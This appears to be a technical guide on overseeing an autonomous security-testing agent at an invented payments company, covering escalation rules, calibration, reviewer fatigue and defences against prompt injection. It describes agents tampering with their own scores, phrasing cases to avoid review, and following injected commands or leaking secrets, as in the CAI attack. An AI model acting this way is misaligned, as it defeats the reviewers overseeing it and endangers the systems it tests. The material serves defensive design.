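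The most dangerous distortion comes from rewarding the agent, or the team that runs it, for lowering the total risk score. Choosing gentler tests, leaving difficult hosts until time runs out, or marking findings as duplicates all lower the score faster than repairing servers does. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents were trying to learn how to tamper with the scoring of their own test, so an operator should not assume that an agent won't interfere with its score.

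The agent should have no permission to write scores or close findings. A separate program can calculate the score from validated receipts and use every retest, including the ones that found the flaw again. If the agent could choose which result to submit, it could submit a clean result for a flaw that is still there. A retest that misses a flaw one time in ten has a 52% chance of missing it at least once in seven nightly runs.

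## Deciding which cases go to a person

Somebody has to decide what to do about each finding the payments company has checked and scored, and other decisions come up before there is any finding. The company's three reviewers can decide at most 72 cases a day, so the harness needs a rule for which cases they see. The harness should not wait for the agent to ask for help, because an agent that has misread its situation may see no reason to ask.

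### Decisions that may need a person

| Decision | Example at the payments company | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a newly found system | An unlisted host answers on the network | The host's owner |
| Run a test that may do harm | A slow query on the live refunds database | A reviewer who knows the database |
| Accept a risk | Leave a flaw unrepaired until the holiday sales end | The manager responsible for the server |
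| Change a live system | Replace a default password | The engineer who maintains the system |
| Report to an outsider | Tell the partner bank that its login page looks exposed | A manager who may speak for the company |

The harness has to send each case to someone who can decide it. A reviewer can judge whether a query is safe, but cannot give permission to test somebody else's host. Some decisions are harder than they look. For example, an agent that finds a default password could replace it at once, but this could interrupt refunds if the program that pays them overnight still logs in with the old password.

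### Fixed triggers

The harness should send a case to a person whenever one of these conditions holds, without estimating any probabilities:

- The effect may be irreversible. The action alters or deletes data, sends a message or publishes a file.
- The action would expose personal data, for example by opening a customer's record.
- Ownership is unclear. The host is missing from the asset list, or the asset list and the network team's records name different owners.
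- The target does not match the task. A server described as a practice copy returns today's refunds, or its security certificate names another company.
- The evidence conflicts. A retest contradicts last night's confirmed finding, although nobody has changed the server.

Ordinary software can check most of these conditions from the proposed action and the stored receipts. A trigger only adds cases to the reviewers' queue, so actions that the specification forbids stay forbidden.

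Two companies that sell security testing describe similar rules. Rapid7 labels each proposed test of a running system as non-destructive, destructive or ambiguous, and requires approval for the destructive and ambiguous ones. In July 2026, though, its testers were still approving every such test, including the non-destructive ones. According to Terra Security's *AI Pentesting Guardrails*, the company's agents may explore a network and run non-destructive tests unattended, but need a person's approval to write to a database or change anything else in production. Neither company reports how often harmful actions get past its rules.

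A trigger can also be too broad. If one in five of the 390 authorised hosts shows a customer's name, a trigger that fires on any name would create 78 cases, more than a day's work. Limiting the trigger to times when the agent opens a customer's record would create far fewer.

The agent's confidence must not override a trigger. Part of the reason is that confidence answers a different question. An agent that is 99% sure a server belongs to the company still has no permission to test it if it does not. The other part is that agents tend to be too confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then asked each model to estimate the chance that its finished work was correct:

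| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking several models did not solve the problem. When predicting before any work began, all three models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Newer models may judge themselves better, but the company would have to measure that on its own cases. Until it has, it can add a case to the queue when a model's confidence is low, but it should never remove one because confidence is high.

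### A threshold for the remaining cases

Many cases, such as an unusual scan of an old server, set off no trigger but still carry some risk. For these, the company can compare the cost of a review with the loss the review would prevent. Let p be the chance that the agent's choice is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the share of errors a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review.

Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the company pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − r)L. The review is worth having when

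c + p(1 − r)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p × r × L > c.

Suppose that 20 minutes of a reviewer's time costs $40 and that reviewers catch 80% of errors. The agent should then escalate when p is above 40 / (0.8 × L), or $50 divided by the loss:

| Loss if the agent is wrong | Escalate when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.25% |
| $2,000 | 2.5% |
| $200 | 25% |

If an unusual scan could stop refunds for an afternoon and cost $20,000, the company should have a person review it even if the agent is 99.7% likely to be right. If a mistaken low-priority report would waste $200 of an engineer's time, the agent can file it without review unless the chance of error is above 25%.

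The company also needs to estimate the costs of review and of errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculated the cost of review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the business a company would expect to lose when customers leave. For the cost of an error, the payments company could use the bills from its past outages.

The harness should do this calculation itself, because models apply very different thresholds. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a reviewer who catches every error. The study gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and asked whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Two other models escalated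 so often that their fitted thresholds were above 100%.

Telling models the costs helped some more than others. When an error cost four times as much as a review, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice in 65% of cases without being told the costs, and in 87% when it was told them and given more time to reason. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a small model to write out the calculation, after which it made only one error. When they stopped supplying the accuracy figure, the model made figures up and its score fell to about 84%. The difficulty therefore lies in estimating accuracy, since the arithmetic is easy to automate.

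The formula assumes that a reviewer never blocks a sound action. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a different arrangement, in which a stronger model takes over the whole task and succeeds with probability q. If q is 0.8 and the costs are $40 and $20,000, the agent should hand over only when its own chance of error is above 20.2%, because the stronger model may spoil work that was already right. A reviewer who wrongly refuses a scan usually only delays it. If reviewers refuse a share f of sound actions, at a cost of M each, the rule becomes

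p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M.

With f = 5% and M = $200, the threshold for a $20,000 loss rises only from 0.25% to 0.31%. Shaikh also points out that waiting for more evidence has value. If the agent might safely resolve the doubt by reading one more page, it should do that before taking 20 minutes of a reviewer's time.

### When too many cases qualify

Suppose that 150 cases pass the threshold in one day and the reviewers can take 72. The company should rank them by the expected loss that a review would avoid, p × r × L. In this invented example, every review takes the same time:

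| Number of cases | Expected loss avoided per review | Reviewed that day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $400 | 30 |
| 60 | $120 | 42 |
| 60 | $50 | 0 |

Reviewing in this order avoids an expected loss of $17,040. Taking the cases in the order they arrived would avoid about $10,700 on average. If some reviews take longer than others, the company should rank cases by expected loss avoided per minute of review.

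The mediator must hold or drop the other 78 actions. If it let them run, the company would give up $5,160 of expected savings that day, and a faulty agent could get a risky action through by filling the queue first. Cases that set off a fixed trigger also stay on hold until a person answers. If nobody can estimate the loss in such a case, the company can rank the case by the highest plausible loss.

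*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a system that answers questions and can send doubtful ones to experts. Each case sent to the experts delays those queued behind it, so the threshold for escalating should rise as the queue grows. When the queue is full, the system gives the model's answer without review. That may be acceptable for routine questions, but on a live network it would remove supervision when the reviewers were busiest. The payments company can still adopt the rising threshold, as long as actions that fall below it wait instead of running.

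Holding actions for later review works when a single day brings too many cases, but not when there are always too few reviewers. If 150 cases qualified every day, the backlog would reach 390 after five days. The harness could drop actions that have waited two days and record those tests as not done. The company would then have to narrow the scope, find more reviewers or change whatever produces so many cases. Findings need different treatment, because a real weakness stays open while its report waits. The ranking should reflect how much harm a delay could cause.

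### Checking the agent's probabilities

The threshold is only as good as the estimate of p. Probabilities are *calibrated* if they match what happens. Of all the choices that an agent gives a 10% chance of being wrong, about 10% should turn out to be wrong. To check this, the company can collect decisions with known outcomes, group them by stated probability, and compare the stated and observed rates. Here are 200 invented decisions:

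| Decisions | Average stated chance of error | Observed errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1% | 6 (5%) | 4 points |
| 50 | 10% | 10 (20%) | 10 points |
| 30 | 40% | 12 (40%) | 0 points |

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap weighted by the number of decisions in each group:

(120 × 0.04 + 50 × 0.10 + 30 × 0) / 200 = 0.049.

This figure is low even though errors in the largest group are five times as common as stated. These low probabilities matter most when a mistake could cost $20,000, and they are also the hardest to check. If the true error rate were 0.25%, the company would still see no errors in 1,200 decisions about 5% of the time. It would therefore need about 1,200 error-free cases, almost 17 days of its reviewers' work, to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.25%.

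Agents often do much worse than in this example. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66 for GPT-5.1 across five sets of tasks. The model's confidence was higher than its actual success rate on all five.

An agent's probability estimates must separate good choices from bad ones as well as be well calibrated. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time and always states 35% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help decide which cases should go to a person. Kaddour and colleagues found something close to this with GPT-5.2-Codex. A simple rescaling of its estimates cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

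The sample also has to be representative. If the company sees outcomes only for the cases it reviews, it learns little about those the agent was confident about. Saketos and colleagues show how this can cause lasting errors in a system that learns during use. A few lucky results make the model look reliable, so the system stops sending similar cases to experts and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their method assumes the worst accuracy consistent with the evidence, so it escalates more often when evidence is scarce. The payments company could also reserve a few of its 72 daily review places for randomly chosen cases that the rule would have let through.

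### What the 2026 proposal measured

*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* proposes that a testing agent should not judge its own work. A separate model, which returns probabilities instead of text, would do so. The paper's author tried one such model, Jev, in his own harness, with one run using it and one run without it against a practice web shop with 13 planted flaws:

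| Result | Without Jev | With Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 10 | 9 |
| Findings rated critical | 5 | 2 |
| Running time | 32 minutes | 27 minutes |

He acknowledges that he cannot tell from single runs what caused the differences. He did not measure calibration on security decisions. The calibration errors he quotes, 0.246 for Jev and 0.081 for an open model named Laya, come from their developers' tests on other subjects. Laya's error was 0.466 before rescaling.

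Such a model can hide a serious flaw when the proof is missing from its input. In the trial, the agent found that any customer could read the administrator's password, but it did not put the proof in the field that Jev read. Jev gave the finding a 30% chance of real impact, and its severity fell to 3.1 out of 10. After the author changed the harness to copy the proof into that field, the severity was 9.1.

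The paper's rule for choosing between reporting, reviewing and discarding a finding is only a proposal. It compares the expected cost of each choice and assumes that the reviewer is always right. Suppose that at the payments company a review costs $40, a false report $200 and a missed weakness $20,000. The harness would report findings that are at least 80% likely to be real, discard those that are at most 0.2% likely, and send the rest to a reviewer. A version of the model trained on security decisions is also only a plan. The projected savings in reviewers' time are based on assumed rates of automation.

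### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Researchers have studied similar choices for decades. In *selective prediction*, a model abstains unless it is confident enough to answer. In *learning to defer*, the decision also depends on who would take over, so a model may keep a doubtful case if the available expert would probably do worse. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) traces this approach to work from 2018 that compared the model's confidence with the human's, and notes that the comparison needed accurate estimates of human uncertainty. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the expert's accuracy change with workload, which would make r in the company's formula vary during the day.

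Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested Jev much more thoroughly, on choosing the better of two answers. They accepted its verdict when its confidence was at least 90% and otherwise asked GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model standing in for a human reviewer. On 1,610 new pairs, 31.5% went to GPT-6 Astra, including 85% of those Jev got wrong. Together, the two models were right 93.4% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost.

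The right threshold depended heavily on the material. On a harder set of questions in the same test, the 90% threshold sent on 65% of cases. A lower threshold, chosen from only 96 examples for use with a different stronger model, worked on the easier questions but lowered accuracy on the harder ones by almost five percentage points. In a later live test on two new sets, Li and colleagues chose each threshold cautiously from 100 labelled examples. The combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but sent on 74% of cases. The payments company will probably need to label its own examples, and the safe threshold may save its reviewers less work than hoped.

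Training may improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to predict at each step whether the whole task will eventually succeed, and reports that this gives a reliable early signal even for a weak agent. The training needs no separate labelling of success, because the agent attempts each task several times and the outcomes are known. Security tests have no comparable label for harm that nobody has noticed.

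### How the rule can fail

Many small risks can add up. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $20,000 loss. A review would cost $40 and reduce the expected loss by only $16, so the action runs without one. If the agent takes 500 such actions in a night, the skipped reviews would have reduced the expected loss by $8,000. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that methods designed for single answers miss the uncertainty that builds up over an agent's steps.

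The harness can keep a running total of p × r × L for each plan. Here the total would pass $40 at the third action, and the harness would send the whole plan to a reviewer to approve or reject. It also needs totals that are not in dollars, because ten pages that each reveal one harmless detail about a customer may together identify her, and several permitted scans may together overload a server.

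The chance of some losses is too small for anyone to estimate reliably. Suppose a test might corrupt the refunds ledger and cost $5 million. The threshold for escalation is then a 1 in 100,000 chance of error. Under the formula, an engineer who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 would escalate, while one who puts it at 1 in a million would let the test run. Showing by experiment that the chance is below the threshold would take about 300,000 trials without an error. Better calibration may not help either, since *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a result that calibration alone cannot stop models from making up claims about rare facts. The company can instead require review of any action whose worst plausible loss exceeds a set amount. A reviewer may be no better at estimating the odds, but can move the test to an isolated copy.

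An agent can also learn to describe cases in ways that avoid escalation. This could happen if its training rewards finished tasks, or if its notes from earlier nights record which descriptions avoided escalation. It can do this without intending to deceive, by repeating wording that led to quick approval. Li and colleagues found that style alone can mislead a judge, though they did not study an agent that was trying to avoid review. In cases where Jev's confidence was at least 90%, it was wrong 1.5% of the time when the wrong answer was plainer than the right one, and 7.9% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

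The harness should therefore calculate p and check the triggers from the exact command, the target and the receipts, and ignore the agent's description of them. Engineers can test this by submitting the same action with different descriptions and seeing whether the decision changes. The randomly chosen cases are another check. If 2% of the cases that the rule lets through should have gone to a person, a random sample of 10 a night has only an 18% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance over 20 nights is 98%.

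## Making human review work

The escalation threshold was based on the payments company's reviewers catching 80% of the agent's errors. If they click "approve" without reading, they catch none, and the company pays for 24 hours of review a day that gives it no protection.

### Repeated requests

Security operations centres, where analysts examine alerts from tools that watch a network for attacks, have long had a problem with false alarms. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, report that intrusion-detection tools often have false alarm rates above 95%. They cite research in which people performed worse when real events were rare and false alarms common. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, studied analysts' views of security alarms and argue that more meaningful alarms would reduce burnout and improve decisions. However, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions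 while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study which argued that false alarms had no significant impact on the centres it considered.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) suggests measuring the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. On the day when 150 of the payments company's cases qualified for review and the reviewers took 72, that share would be 52%.

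More recent figures come from coding agents, which ask a programmer before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle such requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

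A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If the payments company's reviewers ought to refuse 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad cases approves 98.4%, and one who catches 40% approves 99.2%. The difference between those last two rates would be hard to notice in a daily report.

Measuring the catch rate requires knowing the right answer in advance. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

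Anthropic published this result to support replacing most requests with its own automated check. The testers were not working on their own code, and nobody had told them which behaviour the study measured. The payments company's reviewers know their systems, have the job of refusing bad requests, and spend 20 minutes on each case, so they should do far better than 13.6%. The decline within sessions is more worrying, but because each tester saw only one dangerous command, some of it may reflect differences between the people who reached 50 requests and those who did not.

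### What fatigue costs

If the reviewers should refuse 2% of 72 daily cases, that is 1.44 cases a day. The number they wrongly approve depends on the catch rate:

- at 80%: 1.44 × 0.2 = 0.29 a day
- at 40%: 1.44 × 0.6 = 0.86 a day

Over a five-day week, wrong approvals rise from between one and two to more than four. Sending the reviewers more cases could make this worse by making them more tired. If a shorter queue restored the catch rate to 80%, reviewers would correctly refuse as many actions in 36 cases as they would in 72 at 40%. The other 36 actions would stay on hold, so the company would lose some testing, but none of those actions would be wrongly approved.

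### Trust in the machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably.

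Estimates of the bias vary with the people and the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified something with advice from an AI system. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the general public. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimates the bias at about 7% in pathology and found that time pressure did not make it more frequent.

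These figures are probably too optimistic for security testing, because a pathologist can examine the same tissue image as the software, whereas a security reviewer may see only what the agent collected. The payments company can leave the agent's recommendation and confidence off the reviewer's screen. It can also make refusing as quick as approving, which rules out requiring a written reason only for refusals.

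### What reviewers cannot see

Even an alert, sceptical reviewer needs the relevant facts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in products on the market show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative requests in 31 of 290 reports about agents and files. A request to run a short setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

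Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much extra information helps. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and later asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only the file's history shows that the request breaks the rule. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, using one of four screens:

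| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

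Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the evidence. Rearranging it may have helped further, but the results are also consistent with no effect, and it did not help with harms that depended on a chain of several steps. A reviewer who expects half of all requests to be harmful also has more reason to look closely than one who expects 2%.

More detail can also produce false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each. The final design helped people find an agent's errors faster, but it did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In an earlier task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three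 items to an order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

Reviewers may also run checks that cannot reveal the fault. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The payments company's harness should therefore show the reviewer which important fact nobody has checked.

### The escalation record

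Suppose the agent finds a database password in a configuration file on a refunds web server and wants to try it on the live refunds database. A bad approval request might read: "Validate recovered credential on refunds database. Risk: low. Confidence: 96%. Approve?" The reviewer can't tell from this whose account it is or what a failed login would do.

A good record for the same case gives the reviewer something to decide:

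| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Log in once as the overnight payout program, read the database version, log out |
| Exact target | Live refunds database, server 2, with its address and port |
| Owner | Refunds operations manager, whose consent to testing is on file |
| Relevant rule | "Use a password found on one machine to enter another: after approval" |
| Evidence | The configuration file and the database's reply to a port scan. Nobody has checked whether the password is current |
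| Worst plausible effect | A failed login locks the account, and tonight's refunds do not go out |
| How to undo it | The database engineer unlocks the account and reruns the payments, which may arrive late |
| Alternatives | Ask the engineer whether the password is current, or try the login on the isolated copy |
| Deadline | 5 p.m. today for a test tonight; without an answer, the test does not run |

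With this record, the reviewer can see that a phone call to the engineer would settle the main question without touching the database.

The harness should fill in the action, target and evidence from its own logs, not from the agent's summary. For each type of action, engineers can write down in advance the worst effects and how to undo them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends offering "modify" alongside "approve" and "reject", so the reviewer here could move the login to the isolated copy. Hossain and colleagues add that an approval should cover only the exact action shown on the screen. If the agent changes the account or the server afterwards, the mediator should hold the action again.

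### When nobody answers

The mediator holds a risky test while it waits for approval. If no one answers by the deadline, the mediator drops the action and the harness records the test as not done. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the company's coding agent has a similar default for unattended runs, refusing any call that needs approval unless the user has already set up a way to allow it.

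An urgent finding cannot wait. If the agent confirms at 2 a.m. that anyone on the internet can log in to the refunds server, the harness should phone the duty engineer. If the engineer does not acknowledge the call within 15 minutes, the harness phones the next person on call, and then the manager who can stop the test. The finding stays open throughout. Even if nobody answers, the agent still has no authority to repair the server itself.

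The agent should also not be able to wear reviewers down with repeated requests. The harness can reject a repeat unless it contains new evidence. Claude Code's automatic mode escalates to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, the run ends.

### Who may approve, and when two must agree

At the payments company, one reviewer could approve a test on a single live host if an engineer can undo its worst plausible effect within an hour. Two people should agree in these cases:

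| Action | First approver | Second approver |
|---|---|---|
| Open customers' refund records | A reviewer | The manager responsible for the data |
| Run a test whose worst effect is costly or hard to undo | A reviewer who knows the system | The system's owner |
| Make an urgent change that may interrupt refunds | The duty engineer | The refunds manager on call |
| Add a target or extend the hours | The target's owner, in a new specification | The security manager |

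Anyone who requests a test should not approve it, and the second approver should decide before seeing the first one's answer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad cases and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. If exhaustion raises each reviewer's miss rate to 60%, both will miss 36%, so adding a second approver cannot make up for exhaustion.

Double review also reduces the number of cases a team can decide. If ten cases a day each need two reviewers, and each reviewer spends 20 minutes on a case, the team can decide 62 cases instead of 72.

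### Planting test cases

The company can measure its catch rate by planting cases that reviewers should refuse. An engineer might change one fact in a real request, so that the asset list names a different owner from the network team's records. Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. The mediator must block a planted action even if a reviewer approves it, and the harness must keep the case out of the risk scores.

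With two planted cases a day, the company would have 40 after 20 working days. If the reviewers refused 32 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a plausible range of roughly 65% to 90%. A large drop would show up sooner. The reviewers would catch six or fewer of the first ten planted cases about 95% of the time if their true catch rate were 40%, but only 12% of the time if it were 80%.

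The company should plant bad cases at different hours and record how many cases the reviewer had already decided that day, to see whether reviewers catch a smaller share later in a shift. It should also plant cases that reviewers should approve, because a team that refused everything would get a perfect score on the bad ones.

Planting cases may make reviewers more attentive, because they find something wrong more often. Two planted cases a day would raise the share of cases that deserve refusal from 2% to about 5%. The measured rate might not last if the planting stopped, which is a good reason to continue it permanently.

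### Approving each step or supervising

A person can watch the agent and interrupt it instead of approving each step. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of programmers interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often during complex tasks.

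Supervision avoids the wait for approval, but it works only if the supervisor notices the problem before the damage is done. An agent that takes 1,000 actions in a six-hour night takes one about every 22 seconds. The payments company's reviewers are asleep then, and a deleted record may be unrecoverable by the time anyone wakes them.

Asking people to review fewer actions does not guarantee that they will review them better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task. People who had to review every action blocked 60% of these seven. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and blocked only about 40%.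 They chose "ask" for most rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. The two groups did not see identical sets of requests, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, and the testers refused only six that it had allowed. But in an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had asked for. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

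The payments company should choose how to review an action based on whether it can undo the effects. It can let harmless scans and experiments on the isolated copy run without advance approval, while a person supervises and can interrupt them or trigger an emergency shutdown. It should require advance approval for actions with lasting effects, and let a classifier block some of those before they reach a reviewer. Where possible, the reviewer should see a short plan instead of its separate steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, although some of those rejections probably concern how to write the code rather than safety.

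### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
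- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The article does not require a person to approve every step. Its two-person rule applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

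High-risk systems include AI safety components in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the safe operation of critical infrastructure. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as "safety components" of critical infrastructure. The payments company's testing agent is therefore probably not high-risk, so Article 14 would be a useful checklist for the company rather than a legal duty. But if the company used an AI system to rate how well its reviewers handled the planted cases, that system could count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes monitoring and evaluating workers.

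## Defending the agent against hostile content

Most of what a reviewer sees about a target comes from the target's replies, which an attacker may have written. An office assistant can skip a strange email, but a testing agent looks for strange pages, error messages and code because they often reveal a weakness. It reads them while holding attack tools and working credentials. A request to run a command against a server also resembles the agent's normal work, though it would look out of place in a calendar entry.

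T Y and Nath argue that safeguards built for chat do not suit security-testing agents because they assume that a person is supervising, that each exchange is independent, that the input is trustworthy, and that the output is only text. At the payments company, the reviewers are asleep, a run may include 1,000 actions, the input comes from the targets, and the output is run as commands.

They sort attacks on testing agents into six categories:

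| Category | What the attacker corrupts | Possible result at the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The text from which the model first learns | The model has a hidden fault that no prompt removes |
| Fine-tuning | The examples and ratings that later shape its behaviour | It treats one product's flaws as harmless |
| Use | Pages, replies and documents that it reads during a run | It follows a command on a refunds page |
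| Memory and knowledge | Notes and reference documents that it keeps | It skips the same server every night |
| Coordination | Messages between agents | One misled agent misleads the others |
| Tools and execution | Tools, their descriptions and their output | It runs a tool that does more than its description states |

T Y and Nath rated 20 published testing agents and considered 15 highly exposed to attacks through content the agents read during use. They based these ratings on the agents' designs and did not test any attacks, so the ratings identify where an attack could enter but don't measure how often it would succeed.

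### From a reply to an action

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, attacked the agent in CAI, a testing framework from Mayoral-Vilches's own company. In their main example, a web server first gave an ordinary reply, then returned a page with text that imitated a system notice, announced a vulnerability, and included an encoded command as part of the evidence. The agent reported that it had found a vulnerability, decoded the command to see what it did, and prepared to run it. The command would have given the attacker control of the agent's machine. The sequence took less than 20 seconds.

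CAI had put markers around the page to show that it was data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the markers led the model to treat the content as trustworthy. They tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each on an unprotected agent, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded. Direct commands worked every time, while instructions hidden in code comments worked in seven of ten attempts.

At the payments company, a similar attack could start with a customer who types the text into a "reason for refund" box. Several defences could stop it:

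| Stage | What could stop the attack here |
|---|---|
| The agent opens the page that displays the refund reason | A classifier that detects injections and withholds the reply |
| A model reads the text | A reading model that has no tools and can return only fixed fields |
| The planning model adopts the command as its next step | A record of where each value came from, with rules on its use |
| The harness receives the proposed action | The mediator |
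| The command runs and tries to contact the attacker | Blocked outbound traffic and a disposable machine that holds no secrets |
| The agent saves a note about the page for the next night | A clean memory for each run |

### What the attacker wants

The attacker in the CAI experiment wanted to make the agent attack its operator's machine. An attacker could also make it attack the partner bank.

Attackers can also use hostile content to steal secrets. In another of the CAI attacks, text on a page caused the agent to send the attacker its environment variables (settings that programs on a machine can read), including a key for a paid service. An agent can leak secrets this way with a single web request to a server it is allowed to test.

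An attacker may only want to waste the agent's time. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a decoy that could offer an endless series of pages to explore. The payments company has six hours a night for 390 hosts, or about 55 seconds each if the agent tests them one at a time. A decoy that keeps one tool call running until its 30-minute cap uses the time meant for about 32 hosts. The company could therefore cap the time per host as well as per call.

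An intruder who already controls a server may want it to look safe, so that nobody closes the way in. Faking this can require more access than the other aims. Anyone who can write text the agent will read can try an injection, but falsifying a server's replies requires control of the server or of a device they pass through.

### When the target supplies false evidence

*ATOBench* measures how well agents prove a flaw when some of the target's replies are false. The target is a practice web shop with known flaws. A program between the shop and the agent altered selected replies after the shop had processed the request, so the flaw remained and only the evidence changed. Five models attempted each of three tasks 15 times with genuine replies and 15 times with altered ones, for 450 runs in total.

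A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained direct evidence of the flaw, reported it, and had a record that supported the report.

| Flaw | How the program altered the replies | Success with genuine replies | Success with altered replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer can open another customer's basket | The basket appeared empty and seemed to belong to the customer who opened it, for the first two reads | 45% | 40% |
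| A login token contains a scrambled copy of the user's password | The copy was missing from the first token | 84% | 59% |
| A web form passes commands to the database (SQL injection) | A successful attack looked like a failed login or an empty search, every time | 44% | 0% |

All five models scored zero on the SQL injection task with altered replies. They took a median of 14 more actions than in the matching genuine runs, nine of them repeats. In 19 of the 75 runs, the agent tried a different kind of attack, another page or an independent check, but none of these produced the proof. The agents could have obtained it, because the program did not recognise one way of writing the same attack. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs did not help. Agents reported a SQL injection flaw in 16 of the runs with genuine replies and in none with altered replies, although four of the runs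 with altered replies were unclear.

The three tasks differ in how long the false replies lasted, as well as in the type of flaw. The false replies about SQL injection never stopped, while those about the basket and the token stopped after one or two. The agents may have recovered on those two tasks only because the replies became accurate again. An intruder who wants to hide a weakness has no reason to stop sending false replies, so the SQL injection result is probably the best guide to a real attack, although it comes from one practice shop and one harness.

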